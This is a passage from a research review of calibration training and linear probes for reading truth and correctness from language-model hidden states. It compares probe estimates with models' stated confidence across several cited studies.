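The training can also help models express confidence in some formats they weren't trained on. Llama was trained only on percentages, but when Li and colleagues asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the model without this training.

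Steyvers and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini on a different task, showing it two questions and asking which one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to state a confidence for single questions didn't make these choices more accurate. Training it on the comparisons didn't improve its confidence judgments on single questions either, where AUROC changed by −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.01).

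GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had a higher AUROC after training on both tasks together than after training on single questions alone (0.79 vs. 0.75 on MetaMedQA and 0.66 vs. 0.63 on LegalBench). Joint training also improved Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence, but it made the model's comparisons agree less well with its output consistency.

If calibration training had sharpened a single internal estimate of correctness that the model used for both tasks, training on one task should have improved performance on the other. The results fit better with the model learning a separate readout for each task. Training may still have sharpened an internal estimate that the model never learned to use when comparing two questions.

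## How do linear probes detect truth, and how far do they generalise?

Researchers looking for a sharper estimate inside a model, rather than in what it says, usually fit a linear probe to its hidden states. A truth probe is often close to perfect on the kind of statement used to fit it, but on other kinds its accuracy can be anywhere from nearly as good to worse than guessing.

### Choosing statements, a token and a layer

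For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand. One set has 1,496 sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Each city appears once with its real country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries at random, in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might be true unusually often, and a probe could do well just by detecting that word.

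Marks and Tegmark then looked for the hidden states that affect the model's answer. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the sentence, including at the full stop, had a large effect, so the model seems to store a summary of the statement there. They therefore fitted their probes for this model at the full stop, in layer 15 of 40. Hidden states at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself.

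*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that probes were most accurate in the middle layers, in every model and dataset it tested. Researchers can fit a probe at each layer and use held-out statements to choose among them.

### Three fitting rules

The simplest rule takes the difference in means. If μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the truth direction is

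v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe subtracts the overall average from every hidden state, then classifies a statement as true if v · h is above zero. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts v · h into a value between 0 and 1.

Logistic regression instead searches for the v that minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(v · hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(v · hᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This is the logarithmic score, so the fit rewards calibrated outputs as well as correct rankings. The difference in means has no such incentive. Doubling v would leave its rankings unchanged but push every output closer to 0 or 1.

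The two rules can disagree. Suppose truth moves a two-number hidden state by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The true statements are at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction, but it misclassifies one true statement and one false one. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated feature and gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. This direction classifies these statements better, but it would add noise on others where a different feature varied along the second coordinate.

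Contrast-consistent search, from Burns and colleagues (2023), needs no truth labels. It uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The researcher first subtracts the average hidden state of each group, to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "not". If the probe gives the two statements p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

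The first term of the loss makes the two numbers add up to one, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% every time. Training finds a direction with truth at one end, and the researcher needs a few labels to find out which end. The probe's outputs are not calibrated probabilities, because the loss is not a proper scoring rule. A probe that gives 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.0001, whichever statement is true.

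### Why the word "not" can break a probe

In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark proposed a simple geometry to explain why probes fail on negated statements. In this geometry, truth lies along (1, 1), and a second feature, how closely the city and country in a statement are associated, lies along (−1, 1). A true statement adds the first vector and a false one subtracts it. A close association adds the second vector and a distant one subtracts it.

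| Statement | Hidden state | Score, fitted to plain statements | Score, fitted to both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (0, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (0, −2) | −8 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 0) | 0 | −4 |

The difference in means for the plain statements alone is (0, 4). This direction separates them perfectly, but it mixes truth with association, and the two cancel out on the negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training set changes the direction to (2, 2), which represents only truth, and the probe then classifies all four statements correctly.

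If the association feature were twice as strong, the plain-statement probe would get every negated statement wrong. The hidden states would be (−1, 3) and (1, −3) for the plain statements, giving a direction of (−2, 6). The true negated statement, at (3, −1), would then score −12 and the false one 12.

Llama-2-13B goes through similar stages as it processes a sentence. In its early layers, the direction that separates true from false plain statements about cities is opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions then become perpendicular, and they align in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that probes fitted to plain facts in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe may therefore fail to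 generalise because of its layer or training statements, even when the model has a usable truth direction elsewhere.

### Larger models and unlikely truths

Marks and Tegmark compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes generalised better in the larger ones. In the smallest model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

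In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked some of these results against classifiers that used only each statement's words and letter sequences, with no language model. The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers and of the difference-in-means probes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
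| Plain and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Plain cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |

The top two rows are strong evidence that these models represent something shared by very different true statements. Likelihood can't explain the second row, because true negated translations tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text that had no factual content and ended in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. These likelihood probes worked on the plain translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable.

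The bottom two rows show how much the training statements matter. Garg's wording classifier reached 99% on new "larger than" statements because the numbers in each position largely predict the answer, and it got every "smaller than" statement wrong for the same reason. Near-perfect accuracy on one kind of statement is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction. Probes on larger models don't always generalise better either. When trained on plain statements about cities and tested on negated ones, the probe did much worse on the 70-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one.

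Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what the model says. They added each direction to the hidden states of false Spanish translations and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives true translations, where 1 means all the way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means from the city statements scored 0.77 and logistic regression only 0.13. But the likelihood direction, which classified many statements badly, scored 0.70, so changing a model's verdict is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

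### 1,500 probes on one chat model

mishajw's LessWrong report tested generalisation across a much wider range of data, using 18 datasets from three earlier papers. These included film-review sentiment, news topics and general-knowledge questions, as well as Marks and Tegmark's statements. mishajw applied eight fitting rules to each dataset at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, using 400 questions per probe, and tested every probe on all 18 datasets, which made about 25,000 evaluations. For most datasets, a probe got a question right if it scored the true answer above the false one.

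Some datasets are harder than others, so mishajw reported "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe on that dataset. If the best probe reaches 95%, a probe with 76% accuracy has a recovered accuracy of 80%.

Probes in layers 9 and below did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. The best probe used the difference in means at layer 21 and recovered 92.8% on average. It was trained on DBpedia, a set of questions about which category an encyclopedia entry belongs to, but it also worked on quite different judgements. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for unrelated features much as logistic regression did in the example above, did better than the difference in means on familiar data but worse on new datasets.

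Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are. Guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time, so if the best probe on a dataset is only 62% accurate, guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy. When a commenter asked whether the measure favoured bad probes, mishajw replied that the reference accuracies had seemed sensible but were not in the report. Without those accuracies, readers can't tell how many of the 36% were much better than chance. The datasets also clustered by the paper they came from, which suggests that the directions depend partly on how each paper worded its questions.

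In mishajw's TruthfulQA check, 94.6% of the probes with recovered accuracy above 80% detected something beyond likelihood. But many probes did worse than the calibration prompt, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the most information about truth we can get from a model.

### One direction for many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, showed that a probe trained on a single dataset can generalise poorly. They fitted a logistic probe to TruthfulQA answers using Llama-2-7b-chat. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but only 54% on average across eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy in both cases.

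They then fitted probes to 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference in means, compared with 65% for asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that training on all its domains produced a direction that worked well across them.

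These results support a shared truth direction, though a weak one. An accuracy of 70% leaves many errors, and the probes' advantage over asking the model varied between models. On Mistral-7B, the difference-in-means probe reached 77%, compared with 59% for asking, but on Llama-2-13b-chat it barely beat asking, at 73.9% against 72.7%. The probes also had an easier task than single-layer probes, because they combined the outputs of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from several layers.

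In another experiment relevant to the commenter's conjecture, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the original model's probes to it without retraining them. The logistic probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% and the difference-in-means probe's from 70% to 74%. Training can therefore make true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

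However, the model was trained to classify answers, not to report calibrated probabilities. It also had to give a verdict right after the text, which is where the probes measured its hidden states. The probes may have detected preparation for that verdict, which would not require the model to represent truth more clearly during ordinary reading.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording looks less like the text a model learned from. They negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, added typos and stray punctuation, and rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They fitted a new probe to each altered version, so unlike in Liu and colleagues' test, a failure can't result from applying a direction fitted to different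 data.

They measured unfamiliarity with perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens in the statement and uᵢ is the i-th token. A perplexity of 20 means the model found the text about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

Across ten models and four datasets, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as their perplexity rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes, nonlinear probes and P(True) all began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements. P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is true, declined fastest as the wording became odder. On MMLU exam questions, the decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly as for all questions.

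Negation did not reduce the nonlinear probe's AUROC when the probe was fitted to negated statements. Earlier probes therefore seem to have failed on statements containing "not" because of the direction they learned, not because the hidden states lacked the information. Translation reduced AUROC much more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest, though errors in the machine translations may explain some of the drop.

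Haller and colleagues found the sharpest decline in Llama-3.1-70B, their largest model, and the mildest in Gemma-3-4B. The exact rates deserve little weight, because the paper gives a slope of −1.76 in one comparison and −0.53 in another for the nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU. Typos can also change a name or number that determines whether a statement is true, in which case no probe could reliably recover the original label.

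The brittleness results are compatible with a shared truth direction, because a direction can separate true from false statements across subjects in ordinary prose and still separate them less well when the wording is unfamiliar. The commenter's "clearer, more generalized" representation could therefore mean one that transfers to new tasks or one that still works with unfamiliar wording, and an experiment on calibration training would need to test both.

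### Truth, common belief and what the model believes

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements also tend to be widely believed and to appear in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well. If some labels reflected popular mistakes, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

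Training probes without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search looks for probabilities that add up to one, but the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on LLaMA-30B and got accuracies of only 50% to 57%. Some of their nonlinear probes had learned to detect which statement in each pair contained a negation. They also found that most probes fitted to plain statements did worse than chance on negated ones, although the later results on layers and refitted probes suggest this failure can be avoided.

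Marks and Tegmark mainly reply that a rival explanation has to fit all the evidence. A feature other than truth would need to track truth across statements about cities, numbers and translations, including negated ones, and also influence the model's verdicts. Few surface features could do both, but common belief could, and Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate it from truth.

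Another reply is that representing truth helps a model predict text, which is the idea behind *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In that paper's toy setting, the network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that representing truth could help prediction, and consider it an empirical question whether it does. In real text, though, reliable writers share some mistakes, so a model could predict their text well by representing what such people would assert. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Joshi and colleagues, that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. If so, a truth probe might be detecting what kind of speaker a sentence suggests.

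mishajw's empirical notion of truth sidesteps the question of belief. It is enough for catching a model that asserts something it has information against, but not for questions that people can't answer themselves, where common belief and truth are most likely to differ and no one has labels to check the probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that a probe's probabilities are the probe's, not the language model's. Fitting penalises only the probe for errors, so an output of 70% need not mean that the model is 70% confident. Calibration training does penalise the model, but the penalty applies to the probabilities it states, which are scored against an answer key that people wrote.

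## Do hidden states hold better probabilities than the model states?

Correctness probes usually give better-calibrated probabilities than the same model's written ones. But the probes are trained on answers labelled right or wrong, while the model gets no such labels when asked how sure it is. This complicates the common interpretation that hidden states contain information missing from the stated probabilities. Correcting the stated confidence with similar labels removes much of the calibration gap on familiar questions, though on some tasks the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones better than the corrected confidence does.

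### Early comparisons with direct questions

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct questions on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers used yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, science questions from SciQ with one right and one wrong option, and true-or-false claims from CREAK. For direct questions, they took probabilities from the answer tokens, not from stated confidence. Their probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's last hidden state after the model had read the question and a proposed answer.

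The probes were more accurate than the direct answers in all six comparisons, but by varying margins. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% against 61.8% on BoolQ, 88.6% against 84.1% on SciQ, and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK. The direct answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the results there.

GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its direct answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' success to this difference. When the model and the probe disagreed, one of them was usually uncertain. A probe that assigns the right answer a probability of 52% is scored as correct, but that is weak evidence that the model already had the answer internally. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare outside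 CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. A weighted average of the model's and probe's probabilities reached 90.5% accuracy on SciQ, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs and then questioned it directly. The fine-tuned model was 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7% less accurate on BoolQ. This comparison may favour the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change far more of the computation than a probe can. Still, it shows that much of a probe's lead can come from having labels.

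### The same ranking on a better scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a probe with the confidence a model writes out. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast events. It answered 302 questions ten times each, for a total of 3,020 forecasts. A typical question was where a court hearing would take place, and most prompts included news articles. The prompt also described a reward equal to RLCR's reward minus one point and instructed the model to maximise it.

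The probe is more complex than the linear ones described so far. It projects every hidden state in layer 21, up to the end of the reasoning, onto two sets of 64 learned directions. It multiplies each result from one set by each result from the other, averages each product over the hidden states, and applies a linear classifier to the 4,096 averages. The researchers fitted it to labelled forecasts from a training set of about 52,000 questions.

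The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model was close to calibrated when it gave probabilities below 50% and overconfident above that. Forecasts stated at about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right only 44% of the time.

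A rule that turned 93% into 70% and 75% into 44% would remove much of this error without changing the ranking. The study does not test such a rule on the forecasting model, so it does not show that calibration required access to hidden states. Using a probe doesn't guarantee calibration either, since another kind, which used a weighted average of the hidden states, ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. The researchers also appear to have chosen the final probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and probe type using results on the test questions, so it may do slightly worse on new questions.

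On sports questions unlike those in the training set, the probe's ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, both were worse, at 0.140 and 0.178.

The gap between stated confidence and the probe was larger in two general-purpose models. GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.255 and an AUROC of 0.691, while its probe had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.783. For GLM-4.7-Flash, ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe. The probe's lead in AUROC for that model was uncertain once the researchers excluded forecasts whose reasoning already contained a draft answer (0.055, 95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111).

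The size of the gap also depends on the subject. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models after they had answered. Compared with stated confidence, probes reduced ECE by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and only 0.06 on mathematics, and raised AUROC by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. The probes learned from about 1,080 labelled answers per subject, while the stated confidence was not corrected.

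### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison between a probe and the model's stated confidence gives both the same labels. Researchers can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into accuracy on the probe's training questions, then test both methods on other questions. If the curve closes the gap in ECE, calibration did not require hidden states. Because the curve never reverses the order of two confidences, a large remaining gap in AUROC would mean that the probe uses information missing from the stated confidence.

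The probe and the model's stated confidence must also be scored against the same target. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that one response is right from the model's expected accuracy, which is the share of right answers it would give over many attempts at the same question. The Brier score on single responses includes a penalty for uncertainty even when the confidence is exactly right. If the confidence and the expected accuracy are both 60%, the score averages 0.24 on single responses but is zero against expected accuracy. A probe scored against expected accuracy would therefore look much better than stated confidence scored on single responses, even if the two probabilities were always identical.

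Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, came close to a fair test with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer. They also used labelled TriviaQA answers to correct the stated confidence.

On new TriviaQA questions, the correction reduced the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. The correction transferred much less well than the probe to three other sets of factual questions, where the average ECE was 0.542 for the original stated confidence, 0.274 after the correction and 0.056 for the probe.

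Ministral's results show a gap in discrimination too. On TriviaQA, its corrected confidence and its probe were almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.020 and 0.023, but their Brier scores were 0.188 and 0.105. Most of that difference must come from how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

These comparisons still favour the probe in two ways. Xi and colleagues scored each source only on the responses where it gave a number, and Qwen stated a usable confidence in just 72% of its responses on one dataset. The probe also used a whole hidden state, while the correction used one number. A classifier using the stated confidence, response length, signs of hesitation and token probabilities raised Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.825 to 0.858. But the classifier's average ECE on the other datasets was 0.332, so these features don't explain why the probe transferred so well.

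A model's stated confidence can also be better calibrated than a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained for calibration on competition mathematics. After correction, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative.

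### Repairing an answer with one number

Some information that seems to exist only in hidden states is already in the model's token scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures it had not seen in training. This probe predicts whether a conclusion follows, so it is closer to a truth probe than to a correctness probe.

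Villuri and colleagues then examined the scores the model gives the tokens for "YES" and "NO" before applying the softmax function. Let

m = score for YES − score for NO

If the model can only choose between these two tokens, it answers "YES" when m is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, m was always positive but tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers fitted this threshold on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure.

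Setting the threshold at the median of m, so that half of the answers became "YES", also gave 81.0%. This didn't require labelled answers, just knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average of m to the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while mostly preserving the order of the conclusions.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
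|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the score difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe kept an advantage after the repair. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was 89.8% accurate, compared with 81.0% for the fitted threshold, and its AUROC was 0.076 higher. The AUROC advantage shrank to 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.019). Separately, 113 of the 8B model's written answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

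The score difference m is a linear readout of the final hidden state, along a direction set by the model's training. A separate probe can use a better direction or an earlier layer. This helped with the smallest model but made almost no difference with the larger ones.

A threshold can't fix every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B's score difference had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. In another task, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. With two or three moves, the probe's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.587 for m. With four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was only 0.581, so there was little for it to recover.

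These tasks are artificial, and the probe's success on the logic task comes only partly from judging logic. Without the premises, a probe could identify valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, because some false conclusions were implausible on their own. When the false conclusion only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model had checked the argument.

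### Where the stated number comes from

A model's stated confidence could be worse than a probe's estimate because the model forms a poor estimate or because it reports a good one badly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies where the model's estimate forms, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions for stating confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its confidence.

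The model seems to store an estimate at the line break, before it processes the instructions, and retrieve it at the colon. Kumaran and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that separated high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. Adding the high-confidence direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Changing the token just after the line break had no effect.

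They then copied the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had no such effect, so the hidden state carried information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and stopped the colon from receiving information directly from selected earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% of the stated confidences, while cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as in a control test. The model therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer again at the colon. With a longer prompt, cutting the link to the line break made no difference, perhaps because tokens in between also carried the estimate. They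 consider retrieval the main route but not the only one.

The stored estimate reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the line break, so the exact share is uncertain. This extra information about stated confidence doesn't necessarily help predict correctness. Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

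Probes could also predict correctness from hidden states at positions where changing the hidden state did not affect stated confidence. A probe can therefore use information that the model doesn't use for its stated confidence, and this information may lie along a different direction from the one for confidence.

### Training a model to state what its probe reads

Xi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to report its probe's estimates. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and scored them with the probe. They then replaced any confidence stated in a response, including in its reasoning, with the probe's score. Another model checked whether the wording still fitted the number. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained version of the first model on 10,000 of the responses that passed.

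For example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, so the training example kept York as the answer but lowered the confidence to 66%.

The table compares this method with alternatives on Qwen3-14B. The second column in each pair is an average over the three other sets of factual questions.

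| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Corrected stated confidence | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Training on each response's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Training on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |
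| Training on the share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.913 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with their original confidence values left ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, so the new confidence values caused most of the improvement. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.854, close to the 0.857 of the original model's probe and up from 0.729 for the original model's stated confidence.

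ConfTuner, which uses no probe, did about as well on factual questions and ranked answers better outside TriviaQA, although Xi and colleagues ran it only once. A model trained on correctness labels can therefore learn to state much of this information directly. The results show that training can improve the readout, but not that truth or correctness became easier to read from the model's hidden states.

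Training on the share of right answers worked less well, even though that share estimated accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because its hidden states contain the necessary information, but would have to memorise the rest of the variation in accuracy question by question. When they reassigned the same accuracy labels to questions in the order of the probe's ranking, ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.227 to 0.145, which supports this explanation.

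### Does the model know more than it says?

A probe trained on a model's hidden states can output a probability that the model never computed. For example, suppose the hidden states encode that a question is about an obscure politician, and the probe's training labels show that the model gets only 20% of such questions right. The probe can then learn to output 20% for these questions by combining the topic information in the hidden states with the success rate in the labels.

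Transfer to new datasets makes this explanation less likely if the clues are specific to one dataset. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 73% on TriviaQA but 27% on EntityQuestions, which asks about facts such as a person's birthplace. The TriviaQA probe still had an ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions. It must have detected something that predicts failure on both datasets, though that could be how obscure a question is.

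The probe was much worse at choosing between answers to the same question. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was only 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. In the forecasting study, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Both results suggest that these probes mainly detect which questions a model is likely to get right.

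These findings support the claim that hidden states can contain information about a model's reliability that its stated confidence leaves out, but this information often isn't enough to identify the right answer. There are exceptions. For example, a probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 logical conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged.

Probes also miss confident misconceptions. When Xi and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B sometimes gave the same wrong answer in every order. The probe gave those answers an average probability of 67% of being correct, and the model trained on probe scores was also too confident in them.

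## Does the wording of the prompt change what a probe can read?

mishajw suggested prompting a model to be calibrated and checking whether truth probes improve. A brief search turned up no study that does this. But researchers have measured how probes respond when a prompt asks whether a statement is correct, asks for confidence, or tells the model to be honest or to lie. These requests often change the direction along which a probe has to look. There is less evidence that they make truth clearer, and the best of it comes from hidden states at the end of a question about whether the statement is true.

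### Moving the signal or strengthening it

Suppose that, when the prompt makes no request, a model's hidden states for true statements are centred on (1, 0) and those for false statements on (−1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The table shows three things a prompt could do to them. The frozen probe keeps the direction and threshold that suited the original statements, while the refitted probe learns new ones.

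| Effect of the prompt | True | False | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shifts every hidden state | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 51% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Turns the truth direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Widens the gap | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Only the last prompt makes true and false statements easier to separate. The other two change where the signal lies in the hidden states, so a frozen probe's accuracy drops sharply even though the states are as informative as before.

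A prompt could also make the truth directions for different topics more alike without widening the gap between true and false statements within any topic. A probe fitted to one topic would then work better on the others, which is part of what the commenter meant by a "more generalized" representation.

### Asking whether a statement is correct

The best evidence that a prompt can help a probe comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-2 chat models true and false statements about six topics, including animals, companies and inventions, either alone or with a question such as "Is the above statement correct?" They then recorded the hidden state at the last token.

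In the final layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the truth direction accounted for 7% of the variance in the hidden states when the statements stood alone, and 9% to 15% with ten different wordings of the question. The directions for different topics also became more alike. Their average pairwise cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) rose from 0.46 to 0.79.

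The table shows the average accuracy of probes on topics they weren't fitted to. The neural network is a small nonlinear classifier.

| Model and layer | Probe | Statement alone | With a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, final layer | Difference in means | 55.7% | 75.2% |
| 7B, final layer | Neural network | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| 7B, layer 16 | Difference in means | 51.7% | 79.2% |
| 7B, layer 16 | Neural network | 57.7% | 79.4% |
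| 13B, final layer | Difference in means | 54.6% | 78.9% |
| 13B, final layer | Neural network | 68.6% | 79.9% |

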